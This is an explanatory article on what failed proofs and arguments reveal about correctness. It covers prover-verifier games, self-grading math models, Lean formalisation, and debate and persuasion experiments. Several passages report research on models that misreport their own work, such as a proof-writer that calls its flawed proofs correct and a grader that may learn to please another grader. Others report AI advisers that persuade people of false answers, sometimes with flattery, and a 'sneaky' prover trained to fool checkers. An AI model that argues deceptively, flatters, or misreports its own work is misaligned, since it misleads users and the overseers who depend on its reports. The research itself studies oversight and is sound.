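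The idea was tested on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, and the proof consists of the numbers 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the left side, and therefore 6. Since 6 divides both numbers, it is their greatest common divisor. No such proof exists for a wrong answer, so s, the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer, is exactly zero.

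The researchers trained a very small model (6.3 million parameters) on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In the simplest version, the model learned from examples of accepted proofs. In the second, it also wrote its own proofs and learned from those the program accepted. In the third, the examples included intermediate steps of the calculation. c is the share of questions with a proved answer divided by the share with a right answer.

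| Training | Right | Right and proved | c | Likelihood ratio of failure | Chance right after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 0.61 | 2.6 | 97% |
| Accepted proofs, then practice | 98.9% | 78.3% | 0.79 | 4.8 | 95% |
| Proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 0.97 | 38 | 65% |

All three versions were about equally accurate, but they differed greatly in how many right answers they could prove. In the first version, a failed proof is only weak evidence of an error, because the model fails to prove 39% of its right answers. In the third, a failure multiplies the odds of an error by about 38. The answer is still more likely right than wrong, because so few answers were wrong. If the model had been right only 70% of the time, a failure would have lowered that chance to 48% at the first version's rate of proving right answers and to 6% at the third's.

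When an answer fails the check, Amit and colleagues advise the user to have the model try again or to find a better model. They don't treat the failure as proof that the answer is wrong.

The method needs a separately designed checker for each type of question. Interactive proofs exist for a very wide range of computational problems, but not for most questions about medicine, law or history. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory models the checker as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, which people do not do. The same paper asks whether a guarantee limits how often the checker accepts a wrong answer for every strategy a prover might use, or only limits the average error over some set of tasks. The average can be low because most wrong arguments are clumsy, and it may rise sharply once a model learns which wrong arguments convince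 the checker.

### The prover-verifier game

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find such arguments so that the checker could learn to reject them. The OpenAI team used now-obsolete models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers.

The researchers first trained a model only to get right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors were slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions than on the original model's, especially for problems that the model could not reliably solve.

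The researchers then set up a game between a checker and a prover with two roles. Each round had two stages:

- They trained the checker, a much smaller model, to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones. It learned from an equal mix of right and wrong solutions, written by the original prover and by the provers from earlier rounds.
- They then trained the prover against that checker. A prompt told it to be either helpful or sneaky. As the helpful prover, it earned a reward for right solutions that the checker found convincing, and as the sneaky prover, for wrong ones that the checker found convincing.

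The next round started again from the original models, with the new prover's solutions added to the checker's training data. The checker received one solution at a time, unlike a judge in a debate between two models.

The reward put persuading the checker ahead of being correct, so a solution that the checker scored below average was penalised whether or not it was right. When the researchers put correctness first instead, training worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, which let the checker tell them apart without learning to recognise errors.

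Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the checker. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones might have a single flaw, such as an equation that misstated a sentence of the problem. The researchers also attacked the checkers with separately trained sneaky provers. Within the amount of training the researchers allowed, a checker about a hundredth of the prover's size (measured by the computing power used to train it) resisted all the attacks after the first round. A checker a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks for several more rounds.

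The checker also had to be the right size. Training became unstable when the checker was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. When the two were the same size, the checker did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes.

Training against a small model also changed how well people could judge the solutions. As the rounds went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged these about as well as the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

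The game therefore produced one prover whose arguments were easier to judge and another whose arguments probably had a higher s. The helpful prover's training rewards it for making right answers convincing, so a user could reasonably treat its failure as stronger evidence of an error, but would need to know which prover wrote the solution.

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only to give right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. A company that releases its most accurate model may therefore release one with a low c, whose failure to justify an answer reveals little about that answer. The researchers suggest that the tax might shrink if one model solved the problem in its own way and a second rewrote the solution for readers.

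In another experiment, a prover was rewarded only for convincing the checker, whether its answers were right or wrong. Each round stopped once the prover's accuracy had fallen below 20%, by which time most of its convincing solutions were wrong. Over several rounds, the checkers generally became harder to fool this way, but people did not clearly get better at judging the solutions.

The researchers tested only one fairly easy set of problems, and they needed the correct answers to train both players. They also doubt that the method suits subjects where people cannot put their reasons into words. For instance, people easily recognise a face but struggle to explain how they know whose it is. Like the nurses who sensed infections, they would have a low c, and a model trained to convince them in words might have to invent its reasons.

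### Models that grade their own proofs

A known answer is little help in training a model to write proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion. The proof is the answer, so "right" here means valid, c is the share of valid proofs the checker accepts, and s is the share of invalid proofs it accepts. A failed proof of a competition problem is no reason to doubt the statement, because the organisers already know it is true.

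*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes proofs and grades them. The researchers first trained a grader on proofs that mathematicians had scored. A proof got 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. The grader had to list the problems in a proof and score it, and it earned more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score.

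The grader could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained a second grader to check whether the listed faults existed and justified the score. When they added its rating to the reward, the average quality of the first grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate. The second grader supplied these quality ratings, so the first may partly have learned to write analyses that the second rates highly.

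The model that writes the proofs also had to be trained to admit its errors. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. The new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the model's own assessment. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof can earn 0.24 if the model explains the flaw accurately but earns nothing if the model calls it perfect, so a model that cannot find a correct proof gets more reward by admitting it.

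For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model typically identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

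Graders do worse on proofs selected to be hard to judge. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, collected 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics and had experts mark each as valid or invalid. They kept proofs on which an AI grader's repeated verdicts disagreed and dropped the obvious cases. The table gives results for five of the 11 models they tested as graders and the resulting likelihood ratios.

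| Grader | Valid proofs passed (c) | Invalid proofs passed (s) | Likelihood ratio of failure | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 79% | 27% | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 29% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 35% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 51% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% | 11 | 1.6 |

Kong and colleagues rank 11 graders by a score that balances two kinds of error, accepting invalid proofs and rejecting valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 comes last because it accepted most of the invalid proofs. But it rejected fewer than 4% of the valid proofs, so its objections were the strongest evidence of a flaw. A user who wants to know what a failure means might prefer Claude as a grader, while GPT-5.5 is the better choice for one who wants to rely on a pass.

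Graders can also reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55% when the researchers also required it to locate and explain the error as the experts had. When the model rejected a proof but didn't explain the error correctly, its verdict was still useful evidence, but anyone who tried to repair the proof from its comments might have changed the wrong step.

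The same models had difficulty writing proofs at this level. On 200 undergraduate problems, GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.5 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 59.0. On 45 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, GPT-5.5 scored 48.9, and Claude and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both scored 40.0. Kong and colleagues trained a specialised model to grade these proofs and accepted a proof only if it passed eight separate checks.

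Requiring a proof to pass every one of several checks makes a pass more reliable but can make a failure less informative. Suppose GPT-5.5 checked every proof eight times, with independent errors. Only about 1 in 39,000 invalid proofs would pass all eight checks, but only 15% of valid proofs would pass them all. An invalid proof would then be 1.2 times as likely to fail as a valid one, compared with 3.5 times for a single check. In practice, both effects would be smaller, because a flaw that escapes one check will often escape the next.

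Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows DeepSeekMath-V2's procedure with up to 128 initial proofs. Its developers had another model grade each competition proof 64 times. When they averaged the grades, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 73.8 on a set of advanced problems. They then adopted a strict rule under which a single zero among the 64 grades makes the final score zero.

Expert graders disagree too. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to six problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed solutions. Two people graded each one from 0 to 7. Their grades were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one point of each other for 85%. None of the 20 models tested matched this level of agreement.

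The researchers improved the models' grading by having a model defend every possible grade for a solution and then judge which defence was fairest. This resembles asking a model to argue for both answers to a question.

### When software checks the proof

Proof software comes much closer to the ideal checker. In Lean, a widely used formal language for mathematics, a person or model writes a statement and its proof, and the software checks every step. If the writer adds no new axioms and doesn't use the keyword "sorry", which lets Lean skip a step, the false-pass rate is almost zero for the statement as written in Lean. But an answer can be right even if no one has translated it and its proof into a formal language.

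Mathematicians have mostly worked without formal proofs. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article that strictly follows this system. If the lack of a formal proof counted as a failure, nearly all published theorems would have failed at first, so c would have been close to zero and the likelihood ratio of failure close to 1.

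*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) describes LogicGuide, an early system that connected language models to proof software. A model translated the facts of a puzzle into formal statements, and whenever it was about to draw a conclusion, the software restricted it to conclusions that followed from those statements. If nothing more followed, for example because the translation was wrong, the software inserted the word "nothing". The models then often answered "Unknown" or "Cannot be concluded" without having been told to, which let a user see that the answer had not been derived.

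Translation errors led to a formal proof of a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions, usually because the model had left out a "not". More often, the model used inconsistent names, such as "sees" in one statement and "see" in another, so the software could not connect them. The model could also make a series of valid deductions that never reached the question. Every puzzle in these tests had a provable answer, so each "Unknown" resulted from a problem with the translation or the search and was not evidence about whether the statement in the question was true.

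Checked reasoning also made better training material. The STaR method keeps any explanation that leads to the right answer. It did not improve LLaMA 13B on such puzzles, because a model can guess a true-or-false answer correctly half the time and many of the explanations were unsound. Training the model only on reasoning that the software had certified raised its accuracy by up to 17%.

### When the formal proof proves something else

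A translation error can also let an irrelevant proof pass. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator left out the word "prime", Lean would accept a trivial proof that has no bearing on the conjecture. If the translator left out "above 2" instead, no proof could succeed even if the conjecture were true, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. Translation errors can therefore raise s as well as lower c.

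Even when the theorem is translated correctly, Lean may check a different proof from the one the reader sees. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean confirmed the statement without ever checking the user's argument.

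Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean version needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that readers still need to check the written proof and its lemmas in the usual way.

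The differences arise because a model that translates a proof succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result. If the written proof contains an error, the model has to repair it or find another proof. This helps readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true, because it raises c without raising s, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse a written lemma elsewhere, since a flawed lemma can appear beside a valid formal proof of the main theorem.

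Bastounis and colleagues give individual examples of such differences but don't measure how common they are. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general. This worst-case result doesn't show that ordinary proofs are usually hard to translate. Translating the formal proof back into English doesn't avoid the difficulty, because someone still has to confirm that the new translation is accurate and that its reasoning matches that of the original.

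*LeanPRM* (2026), a method for training models to check written proofs, labels a written proof correct only if the Lean version passes and another model confirms that the written steps match it. This second test addresses the mismatch, but it relies on a model's judgement, so the false-pass rate for the written proof is no longer close to zero.

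## Do true claims get stronger arguments? Experiments with persuaders and judges

Most people judge informal arguments by reading them, so a failed argument is evidence against an answer only if arguments for true answers convince readers more often than arguments for false ones. To measure this truth advantage, researchers tell a person or a model which answer to defend, then compare how often the arguments convince a judge when the answer is true and when it is false.

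In most of these experiments, the arguer may know that its assigned answer is false. A model that has made an honest mistake might argue differently, so the results are only a rough guide to what happens when a user asks a model to justify its own answer.

### One persuader and no opponent

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four preregistered experiments with 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, and people got about half of the questions right. Participants first answered all 30 and stated their confidence, then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer and was allowed to lie. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant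 in the fourth.

When a model disagreed with someone's first answer, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was defending the true answer and 71% of the time if it was defending the false one. These figures cover only conversations in which the model's track record could not reveal whether it was right. The model failed to persuade about 1.5 times as often when its answer was false. If its answer had a 50% chance of being true beforehand, a failure to persuade would lower that chance to 40%.

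The advantage depended on how confident the person had been. The table gives estimates from a statistical model that Jones and colleagues fitted to 677 cases of disagreement.

| Person's initial confidence | Persuaded of the true answer (c) | Persuaded of the false answer (s) | Likelihood ratio of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 1.7 |

Someone who is unsure about a physics question probably knows little that could expose a false argument. Confident people resisted false answers much better, even though 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Confident people who were right often kept their answers, perhaps because they knew something that conflicted with the model's argument. Those who were wrong gave theirs up almost as readily as unconfident people did.

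The advantage also depended on the presence of an argument. In the third experiment, some people got only a hint naming the supposedly correct answer. Among people who received no feedback on their answers, hints changed minds 25% of the time when they were true and 32% of the time when they were false. Conversations changed minds 81% of the time for true answers and 48% for false ones. Each adviser in this comparison was always right or always wrong, so its record could have contributed to the difference. Still, if the true answers had simply been more plausible, true hints should also have changed minds more often than false ones.

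In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The truth advantage was 32 percentage points for people and 15 for the model, but this difference was not statistically significant. If these figures are accurate, a failure to persuade raises the odds that the answer is false by about the same factor for both advisers, 1.9 for people and 1.7 for GPT-5. Being persuaded by a person doubles the odds that the answer is true, while being persuaded by GPT-5 multiplies them by only 1.2.

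### Weak arguments and the adviser's reputation

If an adviser argues badly for several answers, a listener has some reason to distrust the next answer. Jones and colleagues found little sign that people draw this conclusion on their own. In the third experiment, the model defended either only true answers or only false ones in the first four conversations. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against an answer the person had got right with high confidence.

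Some people learned the correct answer after each conversation. The model then persuaded them to change their fifth answer 67% of the time if it had always been right before, and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Among people who didn't get this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. These people had resisted many of the earlier false arguments, but they did not become more sceptical of the model that made them.

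In the last conversation of the first experiment, people discussed a question they were unsure about. The model persuaded them 61% of the time, even after feedback had shown it to be wrong four times in a row.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied written explanations rather than conversations. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta that was right half the time. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study. To produce the explanations, they told ChatGPT that each answer was correct, even when it was wrong, and asked why.

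Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Truth advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | +5 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | +3 |

Without support, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, as expected on questions where intuition misleads. Explanations raised agreement with both, more so for right answers, but Kim and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the two increases. Only sources raised agreement with right answers while lowering it with wrong ones.

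People also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so these ratings were no guide to whether the answer was right.

The explanations did contain some clues. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. The sample is too small to show that such contradictions are very rare in explanations for right answers. If one in five contained a contradiction, a set of 12 would still have none about 7% of the time.

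People agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 73% when there was no explanation, and 70% when the explanation contradicted itself. A visible contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the extra trust that a consistent explanation created, but people still agreed with most of the wrong answers.

Sources worked better partly because they gave readers information from outside the model's own argument. When the model's answer was wrong, people reached the right answer 37% of the time if they opened at least one link and 24% of the time if they opened none. People who open links may be more careful in other ways, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. Most people (189 of 308) never opened a link.

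### Arguing for what one believes

True claims might get stronger arguments only because the model believes them. GPT-5 can usually answer questions like those Jones and colleagues used, so when it defends a false answer, it is usually also arguing against the answer it would give itself. If belief explains the advantage, a model will argue as well for wrong answers it believes as for right ones, and a weak argument will show only that the model doubts the claim.

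The human advisers' results give some evidence on this, because the advisers had answered the questions themselves before they were assigned a side. They succeeded about as often when defending their original answer (50%) as when arguing against it (48%). But whether the assigned answer was true mattered much more when they argued against their own. They then succeeded with 74% of true answers and only 26% of false ones, which they had correctly rejected earlier. When they defended their own answer, they succeeded with 56% of true answers and 43% of false ones. An honest mistake may therefore be harder to detect from a person's argument than a lie.

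*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates belief from truth by using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no answer key. In one dilemma, a personal trainer has to decide whether to claim more qualifications than they have. The researchers asked four models, all now superseded, for their views on 300 such questions. They repeated and reworded the questions, and dropped those on which any model was inconsistent. The models then debated each other on the remaining 145, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judging which position was right. Each model argued both positions.

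OpenAI's o3 was the best debater. When both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, it won 61% of its debates against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. To measure the effect of belief, Carro and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings, one for debates in which it defended its own view and one for debates in which it opposed it. Elo ratings, which are best known from chess, turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning:

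P(first debater wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((second rating − first rating)/400))

A lead of 100 points, for example, corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. All four models had a higher rating when they defended their own view, and they also won more often with it when they argued without an opponent.

The researchers then gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides of a question. GPT-5-chat tended to prefer the argument that went against the debater's own view, and rated that argument as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

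These results are compatible because they measure different things. GPT-5-chat compared the quality of single arguments taken out of their debates, while Haiku decided which position was right. Haiku may have favored one position from the start, since it chose the same one about 85% of the time when different models debated the same question. A debater arguing for exaggerating the trainer's qualifications could write the clearer and better-supported case and still lose because the judge favors honesty.

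The debater's whole advantage when defending its own view could come from opinions it shares with the judge. Suppose the judge agrees with a debater on 80% of questions and picks the position it already favours 85% of the time, whatever the arguments. The debater will win 71% of debates when it defends its own view and 29% when it opposes it, even if its arguments for both sides are equally good. Models trained on similar material probably share many moral views.

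Carro and colleagues suggest another reason for the higher quality ratings. Lying takes people more mental effort and often leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories. It is unclear whether anything similar happens in AI models, but whatever the cause, a polished argument was not a sign that a model believed its conclusion.

### Hearing the other side

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models defend opposing answers, each can point out the other's errors, and a judge picks a winner. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model defends an assigned answer and the judge can question it. Researchers hope that an opponent's attacks will defeat false arguments that would convince a judge in consultancy.

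Carro and colleagues review the main experiments. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people debates of one or two turns about difficult reading-comprehension questions, but the debates did not help them answer. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges reach the right answer, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped further. Zachary Kenton and colleagues reported similar results that year. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues reported that debate could also help judges with strong prior opinions assess claims about Covid-19 and climate change.

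Jones and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' work, more persuasive models had a smaller truth advantage in consultancy, where the advocate has no opponent. A skilled advocate can make a good case for either answer there, so its success reveals less about whether the answer is correct. In a debate, the same skill also helps the side defending the truth expose a false argument.

But debate does not always help the judge. In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had three small open models debate whether claims were true, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Each model defended the true side against each of the others. Averaging over all the combinations removes differences in debating skill and gives the share of debates the true side won.

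| Claims about | Judge right without a debate | True side won the debate | Likelihood ratio of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 80% | 74% | 2.8 |
| Questions needing several steps | 79% | 69% | 2.2 |
| Medicine | 76% | 61% | 1.5 |

The true side had a clear advantage on all three sets. On common misconceptions, a debater was 2.8 times as likely to lose when defending a falsehood as when defending the truth. But the judge would have been right more often without the debates. It was a stronger model than the debaters, so their arguments were less useful to it, and the false ones sometimes misled it. In most of the earlier successes, the debaters were stronger than the judge or had information it lacked.

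The debaters' skill made a large difference. In debates about common misconceptions, the true claim won 83% of the time when Llama 3.1 defended it against Phi-3, a smaller model, but only 64% of the time when the roles were reversed. A user who sees one side lose needs to know whether it had the weaker debater.

Speaking order matters too, but speaking second is not always an advantage. In Carro and colleagues' debates where one side spoke first in each round, the judge favoured the second speaker in every matchup but one. In Ng and colleagues' first two sets of claims, the true side also did better when its opponent opened the debate, by 2 to 9 percentage points in each of the 12 comparisons. On the medical claims, the true side did worse when its opponent opened, in all six comparisons.

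A second argument helps less if neither side can reply. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had small open models write one short argument for each of two answers. The argument for the right answer had to be neutral and factual, and the one for the wrong answer forceful and free of doubt. One false argument, for instance, claimed that a Spanish football club with a white and black kit is Real Madrid, when it is Real Union. Another copy of the same model then judged each pair of arguments. The judges sometimes chose the wrong answer with high confidence. Because the true side had to argue in a plainer style, this experiment can't show whether truth helps when both sides argue equally hard. But it suggests that a judge who hears both sides once can still mistake a confident tone for a good argument.

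### Scoring the arguments for and against

A user can also have one model argue both for and against an answer and then compare the arguments. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025) turned this into a formal method in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. For the claim that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough, the model might argue in favour that milk is a traditional remedy, and against that no scientific study has confirmed the benefit. The model then rates the strength of each argument from 0 to 1.

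The claim also has a starting score, v. If the supporting argument has strength a and the opposing argument has strength b, the final score is

- v + (1 − v)(a − b) if the supporting argument is stronger
- v − v(b − a) if the opposing argument is stronger

The method accepts a claim that scores above 0.5. Suppose the supporting argument is rated 0.85 and the opposing one 0.70. From a neutral starting score of 0.5, the claim's score rises to 0.575, and the method accepts it. If the model had first rated the claim itself at 0.3, the same arguments would raise its score only to 0.405, and the method would reject it. A deeper version adds arguments for and against each argument.

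Freedman and colleagues tested the method on claims, half of them true, about the same three subjects. The table gives the accuracy of the simpler version of the method for two obsolete OpenAI models.

| Model and claims | Asked directly | Arguments alone | Arguments and the model's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 77% | 66% | 74% |
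| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 74% | 83% |

Judging claims by the balance of arguments alone was more accurate than guessing but less accurate than asking the model whether the claim was true. Asking directly was more accurate in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and subject that the researchers tested. The models evidently had information about the claims that did not show up in their arguments or in their ratings of those arguments. The 128-token limit on each argument may be part of the reason.

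A model's arguments may add little for a user who already has its answer. If errors were equally common for true and false claims, finding that GPT-4o's arguments weighed against a medical claim would multiply the odds that the claim was false by about 2.8, while a direct answer of "false" would multiply them by 5.7. A user could not multiply the two factors together, because the arguments and the direct answer come from the same model and tend to be wrong about the same claims. Combining the arguments with the model's own rating gave an accuracy of 83%, slightly below the 85% from asking directly.

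Arguments from several models might add more, since the models may know different things. Ng and colleagues tested a method in which three small models write the arguments and GPT-4o mini rates them. Using the arguments alone, the method correctly judged 71.5% of the misconception claims, 69.5% of those needing several steps and 58.0% of the medical ones. When GPT-4o mini also rated the claims themselves, accuracy rose to 83.7%, 79.7% and 71.5%. Without any arguments, GPT-4o mini scored 80.2%, 79.4% and 76.0%. The arguments seem to have improved accuracy on misconceptions and reduced it on medical claims, where the small models knew less than GPT-4o mini.

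These methods let the user see which argument decided the result and correct it. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the method wrongly rejected a claim because the model had given a fallacious opposing argument a strength of 0.9. When a user lowered this to 0.5, the method accepted the claim.

### When a weak argument is informative

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, AI advisers gave sounder arguments for true answers than for false ones, but most listeners could not tell, and true answers had only a small advantage in persuading them. The researchers had GPT-5.5 label the contents of all 3,563 conversations. The advisers made at least one false statement in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a false answer, and in 7% of those in which they defended a true one. A checker that recognised every false statement and rejected any argument containing one would have had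 a likelihood ratio of failure of about 13, compared with about 1.5 for the people who took part.

A false statement was stronger evidence of a false answer when it came from GPT-5 than when it came from a human adviser. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 made false statements in 96% of its conversations for false answers and 5% of those for true ones, a ratio of about 20. For human advisers the figures were 88% and 35%, a ratio of only 2.5, because people often defended true answers with invented facts. One argued that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. When GPT-5 argued for true answers, its errors were usually wrong details in otherwise correct arguments. About half of these errors came from a question that asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or a scaled-down Earth of the same size, where the model repeatedly got the scaled height of Everest wrong.

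A judge needs relevant knowledge to use such errors, and claiming to have it is not enough. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting persuasion. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat better. Flattery was more common in the conversations where the model persuaded people, though the model may have been responding to people who were already starting to agree.

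An opponent can supply knowledge that the judge lacks, if its objections succeed more often against false answers than against true ones. Suppose an opponent gets the judge to reject 60% of arguments for false answers and 15% of arguments for true ones. A rejection then makes the odds that the answer is false four times higher. If the opponent is so persuasive that the judge also rejects 45% of arguments for true answers, a rejection makes those odds only 1.3 times higher.

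Sometimes an arguer gives up without the judge having to find the flaw. AI advisers abandoned their assigned answer in 8% of the conversations in which it was false, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it was true. A concession was more than 100 times as likely when the answer was false. Nearly half of the concessions came from one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, for which the false answer was especially hard to defend. GPT-4.5 made all the concessions. GPT-5 made none in 702 conversations, even though about a third of its assigned answers were false, so its persistence didn't indicate that an answer was right.

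## What failed proof attempts revealed about mathematical conjectures

Mathematicians seldom accept a false proof for long, so in mathematics s is close to zero and the weight of a failure depends almost entirely on c. They also keep a record of conjectures, which are statements proposed as true but not yet proved. Some remain unproved for a century despite many attempts. In 2026 AI systems helped settle four well-known conjectures, so we can now see how strong the earlier failures to prove them were as evidence.

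### Four conjectures settled in 2026

| Conjecture | Posed | Years open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 167 | True |
| Jacobian conjecture, three or more variables | 1939 | 87 | False |
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | 1946 | 80 | False |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | 27 | False |

The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on a single vertical line. The function governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians had "tried and failed to prove it" for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*), but most believed it. Computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros and found all of them on the line, according to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026), and mathematicians had proved similar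 statements in simpler settings.

Evidence of that kind can mislead. The Mertens conjecture, a related claim from 1897, held for every number anyone had tested, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that it fails for some number. The Riemann hypothesis, however, turned out to be true. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes it as 17 million lines of Lean code, which independent mathematicians verified the next day with several proof checkers.

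The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, one such map takes (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another undoes it by taking (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the original. Mathematicians had proved this for maps of degree two, and for maps in two variables up to degree 100. They had also produced many faulty proofs of the whole conjecture, and opinion on it was more divided than on the Riemann hypothesis. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the conjecture in three variables, and therefore in any larger number, since the map can leave extra variables unchanged.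 Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

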